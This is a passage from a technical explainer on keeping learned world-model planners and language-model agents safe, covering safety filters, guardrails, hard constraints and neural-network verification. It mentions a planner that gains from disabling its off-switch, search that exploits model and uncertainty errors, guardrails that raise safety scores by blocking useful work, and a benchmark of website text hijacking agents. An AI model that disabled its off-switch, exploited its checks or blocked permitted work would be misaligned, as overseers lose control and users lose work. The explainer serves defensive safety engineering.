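The *round-trip check* is Tian and colleagues' own method. A small network estimates, from two successive predicted states, the total action that would lead from one to the other. If the estimate doesn't match the action in the plan, the planner adds a penalty. The check increased planning time by at most 3.1%. It did not significantly improve the planners that had lost few problems without it.

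The round-trip check mainly tests whether the robot's predicted movements match its commands. If the model predicts the arm's motion correctly but wrongly predicts that the person will move, the plan could pass the check and still hit the person.

*Worst-case planning* uses a set of plausible models and judges each plan by the highest cost that any of them predicts. Suppose five models predict clearances of 25, 24, 22, 21 and 17 centimetres on the straight path, and only the last gives a guardrail cost, of 30. The straight path's average total cost is 96, so a planner using the average would choose it over the detour, whose total is 99. The straight path's worst-case total is 120, so a worst-case planner takes the detour. This protects the person only if at least one model in the set is close to the truth, and a single overly pessimistic model can stop the arm from moving at all.

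*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a shorter horizon also reduces the errors, because they accumulate over fewer steps. But the planner then can't predict hazards beyond it. In LeCun's design, the critic would have to recognise those hazards, which replaces errors in the world model with errors in a learned cost.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

An uncertainty penalty gives the planner a second estimate to exploit. Plans now score well if the model overestimates how well they meet the objective and underestimates its own error, and a strong search will favour plans for which the model makes both mistakes.

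A planner can choose unsafe plans even when its model is accurate on average. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence that each of 1,000 plans is safe, and 950 of them are, so its confidence is exactly right on average. The 50 unsafe plans may all be fast, straight paths close to the person, which have the lowest task cost. If the planner always picks one of the fastest plans, it could choose an unsafe one almost every time. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that evidence of calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) across all plans does not establish calibration for the plans that the system selects.

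The models in an ensemble can also share a mistake, as the cost networks did when they all learned from recordings without gloves. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* concluded in 2021 that ensembles were not enough to prevent exploitation, and the Wall results are consistent with that.

Checking whether a predicted state looks unfamiliar may not help either. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the failed plans ended in predicted states as close to the training data as real images were. The search had selected these states for looking like the goal, a familiar scene. The researchers also tested how well various measures could separate failed plans from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task, and no measure scored above 0.63.

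Older results are more encouraging about uncertainty penalties. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the penalties were good at identifying where a model's predictions were wrong, but less good at identifying inputs unlike the training data. A model can be accurate in an unfamiliar state and inaccurate in a familiar one, so a penalty that tracks actual errors would let the arm try a new route when the model predicts it well. But the survey also cites work in which unreliable uncertainty estimates made performance worse, so engineers can't assume that a penalty that worked on one task will work on another.

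Engineers can instead measure how often the search goes wrong. Tian and colleagues suggest running a planner on about 50 problems, executing its plan after every round, and counting the problems it solves after one round but fails after a later one. This shows whether the planner needs repair, but not whether its next plan is safe. To test the coffee arm this way, engineers would count burns and collisions as well as missed deliveries, in a simulator that reproduces how people move when a robot approaches them.

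## Can a guardrail be a hard limit instead of a penalty?

LeCun said that his architecture would pursue its objective "subject to the guardrails". In mathematics, "subject to" introduces a constraint, a condition that every solution must meet. His formula is weaker because it adds the guardrail costs to the task cost, so a large enough reduction in the task cost can outweigh them. Engineers can set a stricter limit by making the planner search only among plans that meet the safety condition, or by putting a separate component between the planner and the motors that replaces dangerous actions.

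### When a penalty works as a limit

Suppose a planner minimises the task loss plus a guardrail penalty of w for each unit of harm. Plan A has a task loss of 10 and does no harm, while plan B has a task loss of 2 and does one unit of harm. Plan B's total is 2 + w, so the planner chooses B whenever w is below 8. If the task becomes ten times as important, the task losses are 100 and 20, and the planner chooses B whenever w is below 80. A weight of 50 would prevent the harm in the first case and permit it in the second.

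A finite penalty does act as a hard limit if it is larger than anything the planner could gain per unit of harm. Let J(p) be the task cost of plan p, v(p) the harm it does, and J* the task cost of the best harmless plan. The planner always chooses a harmless plan if

w > (J* − J(p)) / v(p) for every plan p that does harm

Mathematicians call such a penalty *exact*. In the original coffee example, the straight path saves 9 compared with the detour and passes 15 centimetres inside the safety margin, so any weight above 0.6 per centimetre is enough. When shelves block the detour and the forearm lies across the path, the only harmless plan is to stay still. Going straight then saves 180 with a violation of 20 centimetres, so the weight has to exceed 9. If the distances double, the weight has to exceed 18. The engineer's weight of 10 is exact in the first two situations and too low in the third.

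The condition is hard to guarantee in advance because it depends on every task the system will ever have. In the off-switch example, the gain from disabling the switch grew with the planning horizon, so no single weight was enough for all horizons. The weight also has to be larger when the harm is uncertain. If plan B does its unit of harm only 1% of the time, its expected penalty is w/100, so w has to exceed 800 before the planner prefers A.

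The shape of the penalty also matters. Suppose each centimetre inside the margin saves 2 units of task cost. A penalty of 10 units per centimetre keeps the arm out entirely. The engineer might instead set the penalty to w times the square of the violation, which is smoother for gradient descent. The best plan then enters the margin by 1/w centimetres, so a larger w shrinks the violation but never removes it.

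### Planning under a constraint

A constrained planner solves a different problem:

choose a_0, …, a_(H-1) to minimise C(s_1) + … + C(s_H), subject to g(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t

For the coffee arm, g could be 20 minus the predicted distance to the forearm in centimetres, with the limit that g can't exceed zero. The straight path is predicted to pass 5 centimetres from the forearm, which makes g 15, so the planner can't choose it, however well it scores on the rest of the objective. JEPA-Shield, designed by Kim and colleagues, treats safety as a hard limit of this kind.

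A sampling planner can discard candidates that break the rule. A gradient planner can use a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during the search, so the engineer only has to specify the limit. The algorithm finds the best plan at the current weight, raises the weight in proportion to any remaining violation, and searches again. With a weight of 0.5, the coffee arm picks the straight path, which is 15 centimetres inside the margin. If the algorithm adds 0.02 for each centimetre, the weight rises to 0.8, the straight path's total becomes 102, and the arm picks the detour, which totals 99.

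Sometimes no plan satisfies the constraint. If the person suddenly reaches for the saucer, their forearm may already be 10 centimetres from the cup, and every available motion breaks the rule at the next step. The search then returns no plan, but the robot arm still has to do something. Stopping is sensible for an arm with an empty gripper. It may be wrong for one holding hot coffee over somebody's hand, and a car at high speed cannot stop immediately.

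When every available plan would break the limit, a common approach is to minimise the violation first and consider the task only when choosing among plans that tie for the smallest violation. Another is to let the planner break the limit but add a very large penalty for doing so, which means the limit is no longer hard. Engineers can also prevent many such situations by requiring each plan to end in a state where the system can safely remain, such as with a robot arm at rest away from a person. If the next search fails, the system can carry out the rest of its previous plan. This works only if that plan's predictions are still right, and they may not be if the person suddenly reaches out.

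Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a looser constraint, a limit on *average* harm. Suppose the limit is 0.1 units per delivery. An arm meets it by doing 0.1 units of harm every time, but also by doing none in 999 deliveries and 100 units in the thousandth. If 0.1 units is a warm sleeve, 100 units could be a serious burn. Engineers can instead limit the probability of a violation, or the average harm over the worst 1% of outcomes, but estimating either requires data on rare events.

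SafeDreamer (2023) extended this line of work to learned world models. It combined Lagrange multipliers with Dreamer's world model and reported almost no safety violations on several simulated robot tasks.

### A car that is already too close

A limit on predicted states protects the system only as far ahead as the planner looks. Suppose a car drives towards a wall. Each second, it can slow down by 5 metres per second, hold its speed or speed up by 5, and it then travels for one second at the new speed. At 20 metres per second, it needs 30 metres to stop, because it covers 15, then 10, then 5. If it is 25 metres from the wall, a crash is already unavoidable, but a planner that looks only one step ahead still finds a plan with no collision.

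*Reachability analysis* finds such states. Let l(s) be the safety margin of state s, here the distance to the wall, which is negative once the car has driven into it. Let V(s) be the smallest margin the car will ever have if it does its best to avoid a crash from now on. Then

V(s) = min( l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) )

The equation takes a max because the car can choose its best action, and a min because a crash still counts after the car has stopped. A computer can solve it by starting with V = l everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly. For the car at 25 metres and 20 metres per second, the value goes from 25 to 10, then to 0, then to −5, where it stays. This means the car will end up 5 metres past the wall's surface.

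| Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 25 | 20 | 30 | −5 |
| 25 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

A *safety filter* uses V to check each action before the car carries it out. Suppose the car is 40 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the planner chooses to hold that speed. The car would next be 20 metres away at the same speed, where V is −10, so the filter rejects the action and brakes instead. Braking puts the car 25 metres away at 15 metres per second, where V is 10. When the planner's action passes the check, the car carries it out unchanged.

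### Barrier functions

A reachability filter can wait until the last safe moment and then brake hard. A *control barrier function* h intervenes more gradually. It is zero or positive in states the engineer counts as safe, and the filter allows an action only if

h(s_(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α) × h(s_t)

where α is between 0 and 1. The system may use up at most a fraction α of its remaining margin in one step. If h starts at 30 and α is 0.5, it is at least 15 after one step and 7.5 after two, and it can approach zero but never cross it.

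For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop. At 60 metres and 20 metres per second, h is 30. Holding that speed for another second would reduce h to 10. With α = 0.5, the filter requires h to be at least 15, so it rejects this action and the car brakes early. With α = 1, it requires only that h stay above zero, so the car can hold its speed for that second. If actions are continuous, the filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the one the planner proposed, which might mean braking lightly instead of hard.

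The condition is useful only if there is always an action that satisfies it. For the car, a valid barrier function h has to include speed. Distance to the wall is not enough, even though it is positive whenever the car has not crashed. If h is the distance and α = 1, a car 25 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second can satisfy the condition for two steps by braking, but at the third step every action takes it into the wall. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine can be as hard as solving the reachability problem.

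### What the guarantee depends on

If f and l are exact, the engineers have solved for V correctly, the car starts where V is at least zero, and every command goes through the filter, then the car never hits the wall. This holds whatever the planner's objective is and however hard it searches. No saving in task cost can override the filter, because the filter doesn't use the task cost. If the road or another driver can disturb the car within known bounds, the engineers can compute V for the worst disturbance at every step, which extends the guarantee to those disturbances.

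Each condition can fail. Suppose a wet road halves the braking force. At 40 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, the filter calculates that the car has 10 metres to spare. If the car uses those 10 metres before braking, it now needs 70 metres in total to stop, 30 more than it has. The margin l also covers only the wall. A cyclist between the car and the wall has no effect on V, just as a laptop had no effect on a cost function without a laptop term. Designers who use the filter therefore don't have to choose a weight, but they still have to list the hazards. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that the classical guarantees assume both a known model of the dynamics and a well-specified set of failures.

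The exact calculation is also limited to small problems. With 100 possible values each for distance and speed, the car has 10,000 states. An arm with six joints, each with an angle and a speed, would have 100^12 states, or a trillion trillion.

### Safety filters that learn from images

Many hazards have no simple formula for l. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong corner will spill them, but engineers can't easily write the safety margin as a function of the bag's shape. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces each exact part of the calculation with a learned one. A world model trained on successes, random movements and failures replaces f, and a classifier trained on images labelled safe or unsafe replaces l. A third network learns V by reinforcement learning inside the world model's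 predictions, so training it doesn't require more spills by the real robot.

The learned V can be negative before a failure happens. After the robot yanks up the bottom of the bag, the sweets are still inside, but no later movement will keep them there. The filter therefore has to intervene before the yank. It gets its corrective movement from the same calculation, without human demonstrations of recovery.

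They first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because the exact answer is known there. The learned filter received camera images and the car's heading, and its latent state had 544 numbers, although three are enough to describe the car fully. They report an F1 score of 0.984 for the learned monitor, where 1 would mean no false alarms or misses. The filter also reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation, which left more than a third of them. In a simulation where a robot could push and tilt objects but not topple them, the filter avoided failures while leaving fewer tasks unfinished than penalties or average-cost constraints did. On a real arm, it corrected people's remote-control movements when these would have spilled the sweets.

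Learning V changes the equation slightly. To make training converge, Nakamura and colleagues add a discount γ, a number below 1 that makes later events count for less:

V(z) = (1 − γ) × l(z) + γ × min( l(z), max over a of the expected V at the next latent state )

Discounting can hide a distant failure. For the doomed car at 25 metres, V is about −2.6 with γ = 0.95 but about +4 with γ = 0.8, and a filter using the second value would let the car continue. Using the expected value can also hide a rare failure, just as a limit on average cost can. If an action leads to a value of 5 with probability 99% and −10 with probability 1%, the average is 4.85 and the filter allows the action. According to the paper, designers could instead use the worst of several sampled outcomes, which would make the filter more cautious.

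The classical guarantee doesn't hold here, because even a perfectly trained filter would ensure only that the robot will "try its hardest to avoid failure in its representation of the world". If the world model wrongly predicts that the sweets will stay in the bag, the filter won't intervene.

### Treating the unknown as a failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a safety filter can fail when its world model makes predictions about situations missing from the training data. A simulated car has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the training data contains no example of it entering the rectangle. The world model wrongly predicts that a car inside the rectangle would jump to a safe spot in a single step. A filter based on this prediction learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

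Their method, UNISafe, counts an uncertain prediction as a failure in its own right. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement u, separating out the part that comes from ordinary randomness. The new safety margin is

min( l(z), κ × (ε − u) )

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a scaling factor. The margin is negative if the state looks unsafe or if u is above ε. Because the reachability calculation uses this margin, the filter also avoids states from which the robot would later be forced into unfamiliar territory. In one test, a person steers a real arm to pull blocks from a Jenga tower, which can fall in far more ways than any training set covers.

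This is a limit, whereas MOPO, described earlier, uses a penalty. In the MOPO coffee example, the straight path had an uncertainty of 10, and the arm still took it under a penalty with λ = 1. A limit of ε = 5 would exclude that path however much it saved, but a limit of 12 would allow it, so the choice of ε matters as much as the choice of λ did.

Seo and colleagues set ε by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses held-out data. It limits false alarms by guaranteeing that the filter accepts at least a chosen share of familiar transitions, say 95%. It can't guarantee what share of unfamiliar transitions the filter catches, because nobody has a representative sample of situations missing from the training data. The networks may also all make the same wrong prediction, as ensembles did in earlier examples.

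A fixed limit can go out of date when conditions change. The method in *When World Models Lie* compares predictions with what happens while the robot works, widens or narrows its range of possible next states accordingly, and scores each action by the lowest safety value in that range. On a wet road, a filter of this kind would become more cautious after its first few wrong predictions about braking, but it would not help if the first wrong prediction led to a crash.

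All of these filters are also limited by what the latent state records. If the encoder gives a gloved forearm and a cushion the same numbers, the filter must either treat both as dangerous, which restricts the robot arm more than necessary, or treat both as harmless. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways to introduce safety labels. Engineers can train a classifier on top of a finished world model, but it can use only the information the encoder kept. They can include the labels in the world model's own training, so that the shared latent state has to retain safety information. Or they can train a second encoder on the labels alone and run it beside the first, which leaves the planner's model unchanged.

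### The same idea around language-model agents

Most guardrails for language models classify text as acceptable or not and refuse if it isn't. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent that acts in the world needs a safety filter instead, because harm can develop over many steps and refusing to act can itself be dangerous.

In one of their examples, an online shopping cart contains seven items worth $469.89, and the agent can remove five of them before a checkout with a budget of $50. An unguarded Llama model first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. After the third removal, the cheapest cart it could still reach cost $50.99, so it was certain to exceed the budget, even though it had two removals left and had not yet broken a rule. The agent checked out at $118.98. Judging each removal separately would not reveal the mistake, because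 removing any item from an over-budget cart looks like progress.

ReGuard, the guardrail, is a language model with a billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on the discounted reachability equation. It learns a monitor, which estimates whether the agent can still stay safe, and a fallback policy, which takes over when the monitor estimates that it can't. ReGuard was tested in a driving simulation where the model reads a text description of the obstacles. When ReGuard did the driving itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. An equivalent controller with access to the true positions succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%.

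The comparison with a refusing guardrail shows why the monitor and the fallback have to match. Pandya and colleagues trained a version of Llama Guard to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it flagged an action, and the agent reached its goal no more often than without it. When they replaced the stop with a trained recovery policy, results hardly improved. Llama Guard had learned something like l instead of V, so it flagged the danger one step before the crash, too late for the recovery policy to steer away.

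ReGuard also misses some dangers because it overestimates its fallback's ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover. It also needs a simulator that reliably detects whether harm occurred. Such simulators exist for cars and shopping carts, but not for most of what office agents do. Changing the definition of failure also requires retraining ReGuard.

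### Predicting harm in words

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a general language model instead of a simulator. The model predicts what a proposed computer action would lead to, both immediately and later in the task, and lists any written safety rules the action would break. For example, an agent might propose upgrading the computer's main Python installation to get a project running. The upgrade would solve the immediate problem but could break other services that depend on the old version. If the predicted risk is too high, SafePred blocks the action, explains why, and prompts the agent to revise both the action and its overall plan.

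With GPT-4o as the agent, compliance with the safety rules rose from 87.0% to 99.0% on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, which tests whether text planted on websites can hijack an agent. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP. Some of the smaller models used as predictors blocked reasonable exploration, which left completion on OS-Harm only a little better, or slightly worse, than with no guardrail.

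Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) object in *DreamGuard* that asking a large model about every action is slow. Their guardrail keeps a compact running summary of what the agent has done, predicts the next latent state, and scores that state for immediate danger and for danger that is building up. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link. Each step looks routine, but the second score is meant to rise before the agent creates the link.

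DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of gradually developing risks, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps early. It had been trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On ASSE-Security, which it had not been trained on, the figure was 34.8%, and on a third benchmark, AgentDojo, it raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe runs. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, its safety rate was 72.9% and it preserved 90.4% of the agent's usefulness. It can pause or block an action but does not suggest a different one.

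Lin and colleagues also retested SafePred on SafetyDrift, where it flagged only 37.0% of unsafe runs and took nearly eight seconds per check. The two teams measured different things on different tasks, so this doesn't directly contradict SafePred's own results, but it shows that a compliance rate near 100% on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a guardrail will do on another.

### Does more prediction make agents safer?

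Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this by changing only how much influence the predictions had. In the first setting, the agent had no predictions. In the advisory setting, it could ask for a prediction but was free to ignore it. In the gated setting, a predictor checked each eligible action and returned the risky ones for revision, much as SafePred does. They used the benchmarks HarnessAudit, which scores digital office work, and IS-Bench, which simulates household tasks.

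| Agent | HarnessAudit safety score: none / advisory / gated | HarnessAudit task score: none / gated | IS-Bench tasks completed safely: none / advisory / gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
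| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

Gating raised the office safety score for all four agents, while advice alone lowered it for two. In the household tasks, Gemini completed more tasks safely with gating (up 12.6 points), and the other three completed fewer (GLM down 7.1 points, GPT-5.6-Terra 1.5 and Qwen 0.6). Some of these differences are probably noise, because Terra's result fell by 5.5 points in the advisory household setting even though it never requested a prediction. The drops for Qwen and Terra under gating therefore mean little, but GLM's drop and Gemini's rise are harder to dismiss. Gating used 6.3 times as many tokens in the office tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

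The researchers then corrupted the predictions. When the predictions were inverted, Qwen's office safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with uncorrupted predictions, but its task score fell to 13.7. An agent that finishes very little has few chances to break a rule, so simply blocking its work can produce a high safety score. The same thing happened with the coffee arm when its margin was so wide that the cup never moved.

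The designs differ most in what follows a rejection.

| Guardrail | What it predicts | What it learned from | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | Whether the agent can still stay safe | Simulated outcomes | A trained fallback acts |
| SafePred | Consequences and broken rules, in words | General language-model training | The agent revises its action and plan |
| DreamGuard | Immediate and accumulating danger | Runs with labelled hazards | The action stops |
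| Gate tested by Zhao and colleagues | Consequences and broken rules, in words | General language-model training | The agent revises its action |

A classical filter rejects an action only when it has a safe one ready. The gate has no safe action ready, so it relies on the agent that proposed the dangerous action to propose a better one. That may be enough in office work, where the safe version of an action is often the same action with something removed, such as a report without the private names. A household task may need an additional step at the right moment, like switching off a hob, which the gate can't add by blocking other actions. This may explain why the gate did better on HarnessAudit, but the study did not test that.

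Repeated revision also gives the agent several attempts to pass the check. This creates the same selection effect that weakened a learned safety filter when a system drew many answers. ReGuard avoids this effect by taking over after the first rejection, and SafePred reduces it by limiting the number of attempts and telling the agent what was wrong.

More accurate predictions would not prevent every violation. In one variant, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor with a sandbox that ran each candidate action in a copy of the environment and reported the result. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 it got with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. A sandbox that executes one action shows the next state accurately, but it doesn't calculate whether the agent can stay safe from there, so the car 25 metres from the wall would still count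 as safe.

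## Can the guardrails be verified?

*Verifying* a system means proving mathematically that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what counts as safe. The statement "the coffee arm respects its guardrail" combines four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | How it can fail | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail matches what people mean by safe | The rule covers forearms but not laptops | People's judgement of the rule and of its odd cases |
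| The guardrail's network is right on every input | It takes a gloved forearm for a cushion | A proof about the network over a defined set of inputs |
| The world model predicts the states that the guardrail scores | It predicts that the person will move away | Comparison with real outcomes, and a limit on the error |
| The planner returns only plans that pass | A large saving outweighs a small penalty | A proof about the planner, or a check of each plan |

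Engineers can, in principle, prove properties of the guardrail's network and the planner, because both are computer programs. Checking the accuracy of the world model requires measurements of the physical world. Engineers can't prove that a guardrail matches what people mean, because the proof would need a formal statement of what people mean, and if engineers had one, they would use it as the guardrail.

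### Proving the planner or checking the plan

A proof that the planner always returns a safe plan would have to cover every possible camera image and every way the search could go. V-JEPA 2-AC runs its predictor 8,000 times to choose one action, and each round of candidates depends on the scores and random draws of the round before.

Checking a finished plan is much easier. The system runs the world model once on the chosen actions, calculates the guardrail cost of each predicted state, and refuses the plan if any cost is too high. This check works however the planner found the plan, even if the planner has a bug. The checking program can be short enough for engineers to verify with ordinary software methods. As with any safety filter, every command has to go through it, and the arm needs something safe to do after a refusal.

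The check still depends on the world model and the guardrail. If the planner chooses a plan because of an error in the model, the plan will pass a check that uses the same model. A check that uses a separately trained model might catch the error. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues point out that a model's assessment of another system is useful evidence only if the two are sufficiently independent. Two models trained on the same recordings may not be independent enough.

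### How neural-network verification works

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network's output has a given property for every input in a given set, which may be infinite. Most verifiers calculate bounds on the output for the whole set, then split the set into smaller parts if the bounds are too loose to prove the property.

Suppose a tiny network receives a number x between −1 and 1 and calculates

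y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An engineer wants a proof that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method follows the range of each number through the network. Both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that the two terms can't both be large at once. The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the inputs at zero. When x is negative or zero, the first term is 0, so y is at most 1. When x is positive, the second term is 0, so y is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

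A better method, *linear bound propagation*, avoids the split by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves a limit of exactly 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this method with repeated splitting, known as *branch and bound*, and uses gradient ascent to find the lines that give the tightest limits.

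Splitting the problem into cases can take a very long time. A ReLU may be on for some inputs in the set and off for others, and each such ReLU doubles the number of cases. Fifty of them give 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. Verifiers can usually rule out most combinations early, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A verifier may therefore run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

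Another difficulty is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results, so a network can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the organisers of the field's annual contest rerun each counterexample on a fixed version of the software. They don't penalise a tool if the result misses the required output by at most 0.0001, and they accept that borderline cases may still change with the details of the computation. An error of that size hardly matters when the safety margin is 20 centimetres, but it could invalidate a proof that only just succeeds.

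### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The 2026 contest compared 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for each wrong answer. The table compares some of the contest's networks with two of the robot world models described earlier.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Property to prove |
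|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A simulated drone is stable under its controller |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | A picture keeps its label after tiny changes |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | A generated picture shows a car at the requested distance |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | About 150,000 | A picture keeps its label after changes to one or more pixels |
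| V-JEPA 2-AC predictor | 300 million | Over 360,000 | None in the contest |
| RoboJEPA, largest version | 8 billion | Not comparable | None in the contest |

The largest RoboJEPA model has 58 times as many parameters as VGGNet16, but parameter count is only part of the difficulty. A proof is easier when few inputs can vary, and in some VGGNet16 problems only one pixel can. A network's inclusion in the contest also doesn't mean any tool solved all its problems.

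The ViT networks show the gap better because they are transformers, like V-JEPA 2-AC. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that the team behind α,β-CROWN made these networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The networks have two or three layers, and V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor is about 4,000 times larger. They label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The property allows each colour value of each pixel to change by up to 1/255, and a tool has 100 seconds to prove it.

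Verifying a guardrail on predicted states also means checking a more complicated property than the label given to a picture. For a five-step plan, the verifier has to pass a whole set of possible starting states through the predictor five times and then through the guardrail's network. The bounds it calculates get looser at every step, much as prediction errors grew over a rollout. Until 2026, the contest's standard language for writing properties couldn't express several applications of the same network. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version can handle more than one network and that benchmark designers have been keen to adopt it.

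Engineers also have to say which inputs the proof should cover. Nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a forearm. The cGAN networks suggest one approach. A generator turns a requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings into a picture of a car, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every combination of the five numbers within a small range. For the coffee arm, engineers could attach a generator of forearm pictures to the forearm detector and try to prove that the detector is never wrong by more than 3 centimetres. The proof would cover only pictures the generator can produce, so if it never produces gloved forearms, the detector could still make larger errors on them.

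### Verified certificates for learned controllers

Proofs about behaviour over time already exist for much smaller networks. The barrier functions in safety filters are an example of a *certificate*, a function whose properties guarantee something about every future state. To verify a barrier function h, a tool has to show that for every state where h is at least zero, some action keeps h above the required fraction of its present value. Having to search for an action in each of infinitely many states makes this harder. If a fixed controller supplies the action, the tool only has to show that the controller's action works in every such state, which is an ordinary verification problem.

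A *Lyapunov function* certifies that a system is stable. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, one network controls a drone that moves in two dimensions, another serves as the Lyapunov function, and a third predicts how the drone moves. Verifiers try to prove stability within a region around the target. Kaulen and colleagues report that an improvement to the verifier α,β-CROWN more than halved its running time on problems about neural Lyapunov functions. Another benchmark, Cersyve, contains certificates for control systems with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

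LSNC-ReLU includes a learned model of the dynamics, so it resembles a planner's situation in miniature. Its designers trained the dynamics network to approximate a drone, and the proof is about the approximation. Suppose the learned model predicts that the drone halves its distance from the target at every step. With V equal to the distance, V always falls, and the proof succeeds. If the real drone can end each step up to 1 centimetre from where the model predicts, then

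next distance ≤ distance / 2 + 1

The right-hand side is smaller than the present distance only when the drone is more than 2 centimetres from the target. So the engineers can guarantee that the drone closes in on a zone within 2 centimetres of the target and stays there once inside, but not that it reaches the target. They also need evidence from the real drone for the 1-centimetre figure.

### Guarantees from past cases

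When a network is too large for a proof, engineers can use conformal prediction, which uses past errors to calculate a bound on future ones. This method also set UNISafe's uncertainty limit. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, offers it for large networks, but Ladner and colleagues note that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

Suppose engineers record 99 motions of the coffee arm and measure how far the world model overestimated the clearance in each. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest, and the 95th is 6 centimetres. If the next motion comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than 6 centimetres. The engineers can then require a predicted clearance of 26 centimetres to get a real clearance of at least 20, at least 95% of the time. The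 method works for any world model, however large or badly trained, because a less accurate model produces a wider margin.

The 95% is an average over all situations. If nobody is at the table in 90% of deliveries, a margin that holds in 99% of those deliveries but only 59% of the rest still meets the guarantee. Strict guarantees also need a lot of data. To limit the chance of an excessive error to one in 100,000, engineers need at least 99,999 recorded motions.

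Road tests have the same limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver having to intervene, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. That conclusion is fairly weak, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about three million failure-free miles. The conclusion also depends on the roads staying the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

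A planner changes the conditions by itself, because it doesn't pick motions at random. Suppose it considers 50 motions whose errors are independent and resemble those in the recordings. If it picked the motion with the largest overestimate of clearance, the chance of an error above 6 centimetres would be

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

A real planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so its risk is usually lower than this. But overestimating the clearance makes a plan near the forearm look better, which pushes the risk above 5%. A planner that uses gradients can also reach states unlike any in the recordings, and the recorded errors give no limit there.

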